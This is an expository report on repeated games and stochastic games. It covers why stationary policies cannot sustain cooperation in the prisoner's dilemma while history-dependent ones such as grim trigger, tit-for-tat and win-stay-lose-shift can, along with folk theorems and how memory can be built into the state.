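# Stationary and history-dependent policies in social dilemmas, and what makes a dilemma solvable

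## Games over time, policies and equilibria

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all would do better if all cooperated. Fishing is a standard example, because each boat profits from a larger catch but together the boats can wipe out the fish. When the same participants meet repeatedly, the outcome depends partly on what information they can use to choose their actions. A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is a complete rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. A history-dependent policy can also depend on what the players did before, so a player can use it to reward a partner's past cooperation or punish past selfishness.

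The difference matters to people who build artificial agents. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, first circulated in 2017, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained agents by trial and error on two-player social dilemmas, including a grid game called Coins and a modified Atari game. They observed that in both games agents cannot maintain cooperation if they play from the pixels of the current screen alone. The screen doesn't show how an agent's partner has behaved, so the agent needs some memory to make its cooperation depend on its partner's past cooperation. Some games might not need the memory, and in others memory might not be enough. Working out which games are which requires exact definitions of a game over time, a policy and an equilibrium.

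### The prisoner's dilemma

In the simplest social dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives Row's payoff first and Column's second. The payoffs are the same as in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) and many other works.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
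| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoff of 5 is conventionally called the temptation to defect on a cooperator, 3 the reward for mutual cooperation, and 1 the punishment for mutual defection. The exploited cooperator gets 0. If Column cooperates, Row earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for Row either way, and the same holds for Column, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual cooperation also gives the largest total, 6, compared with 5 when one player defects and 2 when both do. Players who took turns exploiting each other would average only 2.5 each per round, less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

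According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation are usually credited with discovering the game. In early 1950, they ran an experiment in which two colleagues played it a hundred times in a row, so it was a repeated game almost from the start. Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners.

### Repeated games and stochastic games

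In a repeated game, the players play the same game, called the stage game, in every period, and after each period they see what everyone did. If there is no last period, comparing the endless streams of rewards requires a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a reward one period later relative to the same reward now. A stream r₀, r₁, r₂, … is then worth r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …, and a reward of r in every period is worth r/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, permanent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 30 to each player and permanent defection is worth 10.

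We can read δ as patience or as the chance that the game continues for another period, and the mathematics is the same. John Nash pointed this out in his written comments on Flood's draft, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

Many dilemmas change while people play them. Fish stocks shrink and recover, and what a boat can earn next year depends on what all the boats took this year. Lloyd Shapley's stochastic game of 1953 covers such cases; Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Computer scientists often call it a Markov game. It consists of

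- a set of states;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) for each player i, which depends on the current state s and on both players' actions;
- a transition function τ(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the probability that the next state is s′.

In a stochastic game, the past affects what comes next only through the present state and actions. A stochastic game with a single state is a repeated game, and one with a single player is a Markov decision process, the basic model of reinforcement learning.

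Gitmez (2017) gives a fishery as an example in *Recitation 6 Notes*, written for a course at MIT. Several fishermen each choose a catch in every period. The state is the size of the stock, which grows by a constant factor, less the total catch. Each fisherman's reward is the logarithm of his own catch, so a bigger catch raises his reward today but leaves everybody with fewer fish tomorrow.

Once both players fix their policies π₁ and π₂, each player has a value in each state, Vᵢ(s, π₁, π₂), which is the expected discounted sum of that player's rewards when play starts in s. This value equals the player's expected reward now plus δ times the expected value of the next state. For a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which Row cooperates with probability 0.5 and Column with probability 0.25 in every period, Garrido-Merchán computes average payoffs of 1.375 for Row and 2.625 for Column. At δ = 0.9,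 the pair of policies is therefore worth 13.75 to Row and 26.25 to Column. Each value depends on both policies, so "the best policy" has no meaning here until we specify the other player's policy.

### Three classes of policy

Policies differ in what they take as input. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) define these differences formally in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, and the fishery illustrates them.

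A stationary policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions, and the assignment is the same in every period. A fisherman who always takes a tenth of the current stock follows a stationary policy.

A policy that depends on state and date is a sequence of such assignments, one per period. The fisherman might take a tenth of the stock in odd years and a twentieth in even years.

A history-dependent policy may use the whole record of past states and actions. The fisherman might take a tenth of the stock until somebody else takes more than a tenth, and from then on take as much as he can.

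Every stationary policy is also a date-dependent policy that ignores the date, and every date-dependent policy is also history-dependent, because the date can be worked out from the length of the record. Usage of the word "Markov" varies. Daskalakis and his co-authors apply it to both date-dependent and stationary policies. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, allow a Markov strategy to depend on the date in general, but find it natural to drop the date in games that look the same from every period onward. The games defined above have this property, so this report uses "Markov" to mean "stationary".

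The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one state, so a stationary policy in it is a single number, the probability of cooperating. A date-dependent policy is a list of such numbers. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger belong to neither class. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, while grim trigger cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents without memory can follow only stationary policies.

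### Nash, subgame perfect and Markov perfect equilibrium

A player's policy is a best response to the other players' policies if no alternative would earn that player more against them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. When the prisoner's dilemma is played once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

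In games over time this test is too lenient, because it ignores what a player would do in situations that never come up. The textbook chapter *Subgame perfection* has a small game that shows the trouble. Player 1 first decides whether to enter or stay out. If she stays out, the game ends and the payoffs are 1 for her and 7 for player 2. If she enters, the two choose at the same time, player 1 between C and D and player 2 between X and Y, with these payoffs:

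| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | −1, 2 | 0, −1 |
| **D** | 2, 3 | −1, 1 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for player 1 to stay out while player 2 plans to choose Y. Against Y, player 1 would get at most 0 by entering, which is less than the 1 she gets by staying out, and player 2 gets 7 and cannot do better by changing plans. But if player 1 did enter, player 2 would do better with X than with Y, whether player 1 chose C (2 against −1) or D (3 against 1). The plan to choose Y is therefore a threat that player 2 would not want to carry out, and it deters player 1 only because she never tests it. Without the threat, player 1 enters and chooses D, player 2 chooses X, and they earn 2 and 3 respectively.

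A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of policies that form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories "off the equilibrium path", which never occur if everyone follows the equilibrium. It allows only threats that the player making them would be willing to carry out when the time came.

A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which every policy depends only on the current state. In a stochastic game, this means each player's stationary policy is a best response from every state, including states that play never reaches. At least one exists in any discounted game with finitely many states and actions, provided players may randomize. Shapley proved this for two players with exactly opposed interests, and Garrido-Merchán credits the general case to Fink (1964) and Takahashi (1964).

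### History-dependent deviations

Lerer and Peysakhovich define a policy as a map from states to probabilities of actions. Their definition of equilibrium therefore requires only that no player can gain by switching to another stationary policy. A proof of a few lines shows that no player can gain by switching to a history-dependent policy either.

Take a Markov perfect equilibrium and hold player 2's stationary policy fixed. Player 1 now faces a decision problem in which player 2 is just part of the environment. In state s, her action a earns some average reward r(s, a), where the average runs over the actions player 2 may take in s. It leads to state s′ with some probability P(s′ | s, a), averaged in the same way. Neither quantity depends on how play arrived at s. This is a Markov decision process, and its optimal value V* is the unique solution of

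V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + δ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ].

Player 1 may use any policy, with any amount of memory. In each state s, her expected reward plus δ times the expected V* of the next state is at most V*(s), because V*(s) is the maximum of that sum over her actions. Applying this bound repeatedly from a starting state s₀ shows that her expected discounted rewards over the first T periods, plus δᵀ times the expected V* of the state she has reached by then, total at most V*(s₀). Rewards are bounded, so the second term goes to zero as T grows, and her total expected discounted reward cannot exceed V*(s₀). A stationary policy that picks a maximizing action in each state makes every inequality an equality, so it earns exactly V*(s₀).

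The best stationary reply is therefore as good as the best reply of any kind. Player 1's equilibrium policy was already a best stationary reply from every state, so no history-dependent deviation beats it after any history. The same goes for player 2. Gitmez's intuition is that a player need not condition on irrelevant past play if the others do not. Daskalakis and colleagues treat the result as well known and add that it also holds for date-dependent policies. This follows from counting the date as part of the state.

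The proof assumes that player 1 sees the whole state. If she sees only part of it, memory can help her even against a stationary partner. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a sensor reports which of two rooms contains an object and is correct 85% of the time. One report of "left" makes the left room 85% likely and a second makes it 97% likely, so an agent that forgets the first report loses useful information. A single frame of an Atari game is also incomplete, since it does not show which way the ball is moving. This use of memory is separate from the strategic one that Lerer and Peysakhovich had in mind, which involves rewards and punishments.

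In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates with fixed probability q earns 5q + (1 − q) on average by defecting and 3q by cooperating. Defecting therefore earns 1 + q more, which is positive for every q, and today's action does not affect future play. The only Markov perfect equilibrium is therefore defection in every period, however patient the players are. Letting policies depend on the date does not help, because defecting still earns more in each period, whatever q is in that period. Sustaining cooperation requires policies that make what the partner does later depend on what a player does now.

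A history-dependent partner creates that link. Against tit-for-tat, as Garrido-Merchán shows, player 1 again faces a Markov decision process, but now with two states, one where the partner is about to cooperate and one where the partner is about to defect. Her last move determines which state she is in, so defecting today lowers what she can earn tomorrow. With policies of this kind, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in equilibrium and earn 3 per period. Lerer and Peysakhovich call such dilemmas "solvable", meaning roughly that threats off the equilibrium path can secure the payoffs of cooperation.

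Lerer and Peysakhovich remark, however, that adding memory does not remove the equilibria in which both players always defect. The proof above shows more generally that enlarging the class of policies never destroys a Markov perfect equilibrium. It can only add other equilibria, which are not necessarily better. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris point out that strategies that depend on payoff-irrelevant history greatly expand the set of equilibrium outcomes.

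The prisoner's dilemma partly hides how bad the added equilibria can be, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 per period, so no equilibrium can give a player less than that. The fishery has no such minimum, because a fisherman's reward is the logarithm of his catch, which makes a catch of zero infinitely bad, and any fisherman can threaten to fish the stock to extinction. Gitmez writes that with unrestricted strategies, "anything could happen with patient agents". The possible outcomes include careful management of the stock, but also one boat taking nearly everything while the others accept very little for fear that the stock will be wiped out.

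## Threats that sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

### Why stationary policies fail

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a single state, so a stationary policy cannot respond to what the other player has done. As the previous section showed, defecting is always the best response to such a policy, however patient the player is. Garrido-Merchán states the general result that the stationary equilibria of a repeated game are exactly the policies that play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game at every step. Whether stationary policies can sustain cooperation therefore depends on the payoffs. If the temptation payoff were 2 instead of 5, mutual cooperation would be one of those equilibria, but the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

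Letting policies depend on the date does not sustain cooperation either. The date is useful only when the stage game has several equilibria, and the prisoner's dilemma has only one, mutual defection. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives an example with two equilibria, whose payoffs are (1, 4) and (1, 2). If the players play this game twice, they can schedule either equilibrium in either period, which gives the second player a total of 8, 6 or 4. The chapter proves that every such schedule is subgame perfect.

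### Grim trigger

Grim trigger is the simplest way to make a player's future actions depend on what her partner does now. She cooperates until her partner defects once, then defects forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described this policy in his comments on Flood's draft and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

By the one-shot deviation principle, a pair of policies in a repeated game with δ below 1 is subgame perfect if and only if no player, after any history, can gain by changing one action and then returning to her policy. A proof therefore needs to check only these single changes, and not deviations that change many actions, such as defecting in every period whose number is prime.

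One direction is immediate, since a single change is itself a deviation. For the other, suppose that no single change raises a player's payoff but some complicated deviation raises it by g. Rewards are bounded and δ is below 1, so play after some distant period can change her payoff by less than half of g. A shortened deviation that returns to the original policy after that period therefore also raises her payoff. From the last period in which it departs from the policy, the shortened deviation is a single change, so undoing that departure does not lower her payoff. She can undo the earlier departures in the same way, from last to first, until she is back at her original policy. The shortened deviation therefore did not raise her payoff, which is a contradiction.

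For grim trigger, only two kinds of history need checking. If nobody has defected, following the policy is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting once earns 5 now and 1 in every later period, a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

Once somebody has defected, the partner will defect forever whatever the player does, so cooperating would earn her 0 instead of 1, and defecting is best at any δ. Two grim trigger players are therefore in a subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when δ is at least 1/2. In Garrido-Merchán's figures, cooperating is worth 5.0 and defecting 5.67 at δ = 0.4, while cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5 at δ = 0.6. He warns that an experiment in which agents defect at 0.4 and cooperate at 0.6 may have measured this threshold and nothing about the learning algorithm.

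In grim trigger, it matters that a defection by either player sets off the punishment. Many descriptions have each player respond only to the partner's defections, and *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of course notes, points out that this version is not subgame perfect. Suppose Row defects once by mistake. Column will now defect forever, but because Column has not defected yet, Row's policy is to cooperate in the next period. She would earn 0 in that period, when defecting would earn her 1. The problem goes away if Row's own defection also moves her to permanent defection.

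### How an unused threat can work

Two grim trigger players cooperate in every period, and so do two players who cooperate unconditionally. The two pairs produce identical records of play, but only the grim trigger pair is in equilibrium. The following table, from *Repeated Games*, gives Row's average payoff per period at δ = 3/4.

| Row's policy | Column always cooperates | Column always defects | Column uses grim trigger |
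|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Grim trigger** | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |

Constant defection earns Row 5 per period if Column always cooperates, but only 2 if Column plays grim trigger. Against grim trigger, Row cooperates because that earns her 3, so the payoff of 2 never appears in the record. To explain her behaviour, we therefore have to know what Column would do if she defected, even though she never does.

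In the table, unconditional cooperation earns 3 against grim trigger, the same as grim trigger earns against itself. A player whose partner never defects therefore loses nothing by dropping the threat to punish defection. Once she has dropped it, her partner can earn 5 per period at her expense by defecting.

For the threat to affect Row's decision, she must also expect Column to carry it out. Grim trigger meets this condition because both players switch to defection together, and mutual defection is an equilibrium of the stage game. Column would not want to return to cooperation alone, and Row knows this. Punishing can also leave the punisher worse off than not punishing, and then the threat may deter only if the other player doesn't consider whether the punisher would want to carry it out. Tit-for-tat, the best-known policy for this game, has this problem.

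### Tit-for-tat

Against a tit-for-tat partner, Row's last move decides whether he is about to cooperate or to defect, and only three courses of action could be best for her. She can always cooperate, always defect, or alternate, defecting whenever her partner is about to cooperate and cooperating whenever he is about to defect. Alternating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²). This is more than 3/(1 − δ) when δ is below 2/3. Garrido-Merchán computes these values:

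| Row's conduct against tit-for-tat | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 7.5 | 15 |
| **Always defect** | 6.5 | 9 |
| **Alternate** | 7.81 | 13.89 |

Tit-for-tat deters defection less than grim trigger does, because Row can end the punishment by cooperating once. Against either strategy, constant defection stops being better than cooperating at δ = 1/2, but against tit-for-tat, alternating between defection and cooperation remains better until δ = 2/3. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3.

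At these payoffs, they are not in a subgame perfect one for any δ. The quickest proof, from Kalai, Samet and Stanford's *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), starts with two histories that leave Column with the same plan for the future. Row faces the same problem after both, so if she responds optimally after both, she must earn the same amount from then on.

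Suppose first that Row has just cooperated. Column will cooperate next and copy her from then on, whether he has just cooperated or defected. But Row's own tit-for-tat policy makes her next move depend on which he did. If Column cooperated, they continue cooperating and she earns 3/(1 − δ). If he defected, she defects now, he defects in the next round, and they keep taking turns, which earns her 5/(1 − δ²). These amounts are equal only at δ = 2/3.

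If Row has just defected, Column will defect next whatever he has just done. If he has just cooperated, the players take turns defecting, with Row receiving 0 first, and she earns 5δ/(1 − δ²). If he has just defected, both defect forever and she earns 1/(1 − δ). Row faces the same choice in both cases, so tit-for-tat can be optimal in both only if these amounts are equal, which requires δ = 1/4. Since δ cannot be both 2/3 and 1/4, there is always some history after which tit-for-tat is not optimal. At δ = 2/3, for example, two tit-for-tat players who have both just defected can expect 3 each from the rest of the game, but either could get 6 by cooperating once and then returning to tit-for-tat.

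The calculation also shows why the threat is not credible. The threat deters defection only when δ is at least 2/3. But when δ is above 2/3, Row does better to overlook Column's defection and keep cooperating than to punish it and start a cycle of retaliation. So except when δ is exactly 2/3, Row would prefer not to carry out any threat that is strong enough to deter Column.

With some other payoffs, two tit-for-tat players can be in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Kalai and his co-authors derive the payoffs that allow this. The temptation and the exploited cooperator's payoff must add up to the same total as the reward and the punishment. Here the totals are 5 and 4, so the condition fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an exchange game that satisfies it. Two people each own a cap but prefer the other's, which is worth k times as much to them. Keeping your own cap while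 receiving the other is worth 1 + k, swapping is worth k, keeping only your own is worth 1, and giving yours away for nothing is worth 0. With k = 2, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the same as in *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* checks tit-for-tat after all four possible outcomes of the previous period and finds it subgame perfect only at δ = 1/2. In general, tit-for-tat is subgame perfect in the exchange game only when δ is exactly 1/k.

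Kalai and colleagues call such an equilibrium "in a sense, accidental", and they prove that the problem extends well beyond tit-for-tat. They call a policy reactive if it depends only on the partner's past moves. If Column's policy is reactive, Row's can be anything, and the pair remains subgame perfect as Row's discount factor varies over some interval, however small, then both players defect in every period. Column's policy ignores his own past moves, so changing those moves must not change Row's payoff afterwards. For this to hold at every discount factor in the interval, her reward in each period must also stay the same. All four payoffs in the table differ, so the whole course of play must stay the same too. Column's past moves therefore have no effect on his future, and he has no reason not to defect.

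Given this result, a repaired grim trigger must make players respond to their own defections as well as their partner's. Both players then know when a punishment has begun and when it is over, so the punishment can be credible at more than an isolated discount factor.

### Shorter punishments and win-stay-lose-shift

Permanent defection is a severe response to a single lapse. Suppose instead that after any defection both players defect for k periods and then return to cooperation. A defector gains 2 at once, 5 instead of 3, and loses 2 in each of the k periods of punishment, when she gets 1 instead of 3. Cooperation is an equilibrium if

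δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1.

The condition in *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* is the same, because at payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 the immediate gain from defecting also equals the loss per period of punishment. Two periods of punishment are enough when the discount factor δ is at least about 0.618, and three are enough when it is at least about 0.544. As the number of punishment periods k grows, the threshold falls towards 1/2, the threshold for grim trigger. These equilibria are subgame perfect, because no player can shorten a punishment by cooperating during it.

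With k = 1, the condition would require δ to be 1. This case arises with win-stay-lose-shift, which Nowak and Sigmund proposed as an improvement on tit-for-tat. A player using it cooperates in the first period, then cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous period and defects otherwise. If Row defects once against such a partner and then follows the policy herself, both defect in the next period and cooperate in the one after. Over the first two periods she earns 5 + δ, compared with 3 + 3δ for cooperating, so defecting once is better for her whenever δ is below 1.

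Lerer and Peysakhovich write that tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift both stabilize cooperation by creating consequences for defection. At these payoffs, the consequences under win-stay-lose-shift are too small to sustain cooperation. The table shows that they become large enough when the temptation is reduced slightly, to 4, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| Both players use | Temptation 5: Nash | Temptation 5: subgame perfect | Temptation 4: Nash | Temptation 4: subgame perfect |
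|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | δ ≥ 1/2 | δ ≥ 1/2 | δ ≥ 1/3 | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | δ ≥ 2/3 | never | δ ≥ 1/3 | only δ = 1/3 |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | never | never | δ ≥ 1/2 | δ ≥ 1/2 |

With the lower temptation, win-stay-lose-shift is subgame perfect over a range of discount factors, while tit-for-tat is never subgame perfect over a range. A player who uses win-stay-lose-shift looks at her own last move as well as the other player's, which Kalai and his co-authors found necessary. Whether a policy sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on the payoffs and the discount factor.

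### Games with a known last period

All of these threats require later periods in which to carry them out. If the players know which period is the last, both will defect in it whatever has happened before. Nothing they do in the second-to-last period can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period, even if they remember every earlier move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a commonly known upper limit on the game's length is enough to start this argument. A constant δ prevents it because the game then has no such limit, although the chance that it is still going keeps shrinking. Kreps et al. showed in 1982 that doubt about the partner can also prevent it. If a player thinks her partner might be using tit-for-tat, the finite game has equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end.

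The argument also relies on the stage game having a single equilibrium. If it has more than one, history can matter even in a two-period game. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents, A and B. In the first period only A's choice matters, and A can give up 0.1 to give B 1. In the second only B's choice matters, and B can give A 9 without reducing its own payoff. Between the periods, a fair coin selects one of two states. In one state B receives 10 whatever the agents do, so B's expected payoff from the second period is always 5.

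If policies may depend only on the state, B can react to the coin but not to what A did, so A has no reason to give up the 0.1. B is indifferent about helping and may help in neither state, in one or in both. The three resulting equilibrium outcomes, with A's expected return first, are (0, 5), (4.5, 5) and (9, 5). If policies may depend on history, B can make its help conditional on A helping first, and A will give up 0.1 for a chance at 9. A numerical search by Lu and colleagues through the deterministic policies found two additional outcomes, (4.4, 6) and (8.9, 6). History benefits B here, raising its return from 5 to 6 and the best total from 14 to 14.9, while A's best outcome is still the 9 available without it.

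Strictly speaking, the example is evidence, as Lu and colleagues claim, that history-dependent policies can support reciprocity. But B's threat to withhold help is credible only because B is indifferent between helping and not helping. If helping lowers B's payoff by 0.01, B never helps in the second period, so A never helps in the first, and the only subgame perfect outcome is (0, 5). If helping instead raises B's payoff by 0.01, B helps no matter what A did, so A keeps the 0.1, and the only subgame perfect outcome is (9, 5.01). Reciprocity, which now gives A 8.9 and B 6.01, is still a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on a threat that B would not want to carry out. Any change in B's payoff from helping, up or down, therefore removes reciprocity from the subgame perfect equilibria. Grim trigger is much less fragile, because a small change in the payoffs moves its threshold only slightly.

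Threats in a short game can be sturdy too, if the stage game has several equilibria and the players have strict reasons to keep to each of them. *Repeated Games* works through this one, which the players play twice without discounting:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Middle** | 0, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 6 | 0, 3 |

Top-Left and Middle-Right are equilibria of the stage game, but Bottom-Left is not, because Row could get 5 instead of 3 by switching to Top. The players can still play Bottom-Left in the first period if they plan to play Top-Left in the second as a reward, or Middle-Right if anyone has deviated. Row then gets 3 + 5 = 8 by complying and at most 5 + 1 = 6 by deviating. Column has no reason to deviate in the first period, because Left gives him 6 and Right gives him 3. In the second period, each player would lose by deviating alone from the planned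 equilibrium, so the plan still works if the payoffs change slightly.

The chapter's own illustration of reputation is more fragile because Column's threat, like B's, depends on a tie: he chooses between two replies that each give him a payoff of 1. The illustration still gives both players more than any schedule of stage equilibria could, with totals of 11 and 4 compared with at most 10 and 2.

In 1985, Benoit and Krishna proved a general result for finitely repeated games. In the two-player case, if each player does better in one equilibrium of the stage game than in another, a long enough repetition can bring average payoffs close to any feasible pair that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other can hold them to. In the last periods, the players can reward earlier behavior with the better equilibrium or punish it with the worse one. The prisoner's dilemma has only one stage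 equilibrium, so cooperation in it requires a game with no fixed last period.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger sustains a payoff of 3 for each player, and the same method sustains many others. Folk theorems describe which payoffs are possible in equilibrium. James Friedman published the basic one in 1971. It covers any average payoffs that the players can produce and that give each of them more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does. If δ is close enough to 1, a subgame perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields those payoffs.

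The proof in *Repeated Games* generalizes grim trigger. The players follow an agreed plan and revert to the stage equilibrium forever if anyone departs from it. Let v be a player's payoff per period under the plan, u* her payoff in the stage equilibrium and û the most she can get in one period by deviating. Deviating doesn't pay if

δ ≥ (û − v)/(û − u*).

For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2, the threshold from before.

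Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended the theorem in 1986 by allowing harsher punishments. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. It is never more than her payoff in a stage equilibrium and can be much less. No equilibrium can give her less than her minmax payoff, and Fudenberg and Maskin showed that patient players can sustain essentially everything above it. Holding someone to her minmax payoff may hurt the punishers, so the equilibrium has to reward them later to make the threat credible. In Garrido-Merchán's statement of the theorem, the set of payoffs above the minmax must have as many dimensions as there are players, which leaves room to reward one player without rewarding everyone. He also assumes that the players can all observe a shared random draw in each period. Without it, they can still come as close as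 they like to the same payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma the minmax payoff is 1, the same as the payoff of mutual defection, so Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem adds nothing to Friedman's. The set of sustainable payoffs is still large, because it contains every average of the four outcomes in the payoff table that gives both players more than 1. Garrido-Merchán calculates that one player can receive as much as 4.327 while the other gets 1.01.

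Such a lopsided arrangement can hold together. Suppose that in each period a shared random draw tells Row to defect with probability 0.65 and to cooperate otherwise, while Column always cooperates. Row averages 4.3 and Column 1.05. If either departs from the plan, both defect forever. Column is most tempted when Row cooperates, since defecting then gains him 2. But it lowers his average payoff by 0.05 in every later period, so he complies if 0.05δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 40/41 (about 0.976). A very patient Column thus accepts exploitation in most periods because refusing would leave him slightly worse off, so the threat of permanent defection that sustains cooperation at δ = 1/2 can also sustain something close to extortion.

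Two equally patient players could also be in an equilibrium that gives each barely more than 1. Garrido-Merchán concludes that the statement that two agents reached an equilibrium of this game "conveys almost nothing", since it rules out only payoffs that are infeasible or below the minmax. The theorems extend to stochastic games only under further conditions, because a defection in those games can change the state as well as the partner's behaviour.

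## What counts as the state

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger depends on history only because the game has a single state. If the state included whether anyone had ever defected, grim trigger would be a stationary policy. Whether a policy is stationary therefore depends on how we describe the game, so two descriptions of the same dilemma can lead to opposite conclusions about whether stationary policies sustain cooperation.

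### Adding memory to the state

Grim trigger needs one bit of memory. The bit starts at 0, changes to 1 when either player defects, and then stays at 1. A player cooperates at 0 and defects at 1. If the bit is part of the state, the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a stochastic game with two states that have the same payoffs. Grim trigger is then a stationary policy, and two players who use it are in a Markov perfect equilibrium under the same condition as before, δ ≥ 1/2.

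The same construction works for any policy that a finite automaton can carry out. A finite automaton has finitely many memory states, a rule for updating the memory after each period, and a rule for choosing an action based on the memory and the game's state. We define an enlarged game whose state is the pair (s, m), where s is the original game's state and m is the memory state. Rewards and changes in s follow the original rules, and changes in m follow the updating rule. The player needs only the pair to choose an action, so the policy is stationary in the enlarged game.

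Garrido-Merchán notes that a player whose partner uses a fixed automaton can find her best reply by ordinary dynamic programming once she adds the partner's memory states to the state of the game. An equilibrium of this enlarged game remains an equilibrium even when players can remember more than the automaton does, because no player can gain by deviating from a stationary equilibrium to a history-dependent policy.

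Another common choice is to record what both players did in the last period. Lerer and Peysakhovich do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and start the game as if both players had just cooperated. The record has four possible values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies, including the familiar ones below. C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and Row's last move is listed first.

| Row's policy | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
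|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | C | D | D | D |
| **Tit-for-tat** | C | D | C | D |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | C | D | D | C |
| **Always defect** | D | D | D | D |

Grim trigger in this table is slightly more forgiving than the one-bit version. If both players happen to cooperate during a punishment, the record shows mutual cooperation and they go on cooperating. In the one-bit version, the bit would stay at 1 and they would return to defecting. They differ because the record contains everything about one period but nothing about earlier ones, while the bit can store a single fact indefinitely.

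The first version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's paper, from July 2017, introduces a "simple memory augmentation" that gives player i a memory variable Mᵢ in addition to the game's state s. For grim trigger, Mᵢ is a bit that becomes 1 after a deviation. Their agent for more complicated games punishes for a limited time, so its memory includes the number k of punishment periods remaining. Its partner in effect plays a game whose state is (s, k).

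If the state is the complete history, every policy is stationary, so the term "stationary" no longer distinguishes some policies from others. The number of possible states also grows exponentially. Each period of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so there are 4ᵗ⁻¹ possible histories before period t. A policy for ten periods must give a probability of cooperating after each of 349,525 histories, and there are 2³⁴⁹⁵²⁵ deterministic policies. In Coins, each player has four moves and a game lasts 500 steps on average. More than 10⁶⁰⁰ different sequences of moves can precede the 500th step. A learning agent would almost never see the same history twice, so it could not learn from experience what to do after each one. Storing only a bit or a counter avoids this problem, provided the designer knows which information the policy needs.

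### Payoff-relevant states

A programmer can add any variable to the state. Maskin and Tirole include only what matters for future payoffs, and they derive the state from the rules of the game instead of accepting the programmer's list of variables.

They begin with all the possible histories and sort them into groups, separately for each player. A way of grouping the histories is consistent if any two histories in the same group for a player satisfy two conditions:

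- The same actions are available to everyone from then on.
- Provided that the other players' policies ignore the differences within their own groups, the player has the same preferences over her own continuation policies after both histories.

Maskin and Tirole use the coarsest consistent grouping of histories, the one that merges the most histories. Its groups are the payoff-relevant states, and a Markov policy prescribes the same behaviour after every history in a group.

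There is only one coarsest grouping. We can merge any two consistent groupings by putting two histories together whenever a chain of histories connects them and all neighboring histories in the chain share a group in at least one of the original groupings. If the other players ignore everything that the merged grouping ignores, a player's preferences are the same at neighboring histories and therefore at both ends of the chain, so the merged grouping is consistent too. Maskin and Tirole's proof relies on having finitely many histories of a given length. Greinecker (2009), in *Payoff-Relevant States in Dynamic Games with Infinite Action Spaces*, extended the result to infinite action sets, such as a fisherman's possible catches, and to stationary policies, for which histories of different lengths can share a group.

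A player has the same preferences after two histories exactly when her expected payoffs after one equal α times her expected payoffs after the other, plus β, where α is positive and both numbers are the same for all her continuation policies. Rescaling payoffs this way changes none of her choices, even between gambles. The definition has to allow it because rewards already received add a constant to a player's total, and discounting multiplies later rewards by a smaller number. Otherwise, most histories would count as different for reasons that no player cares about.

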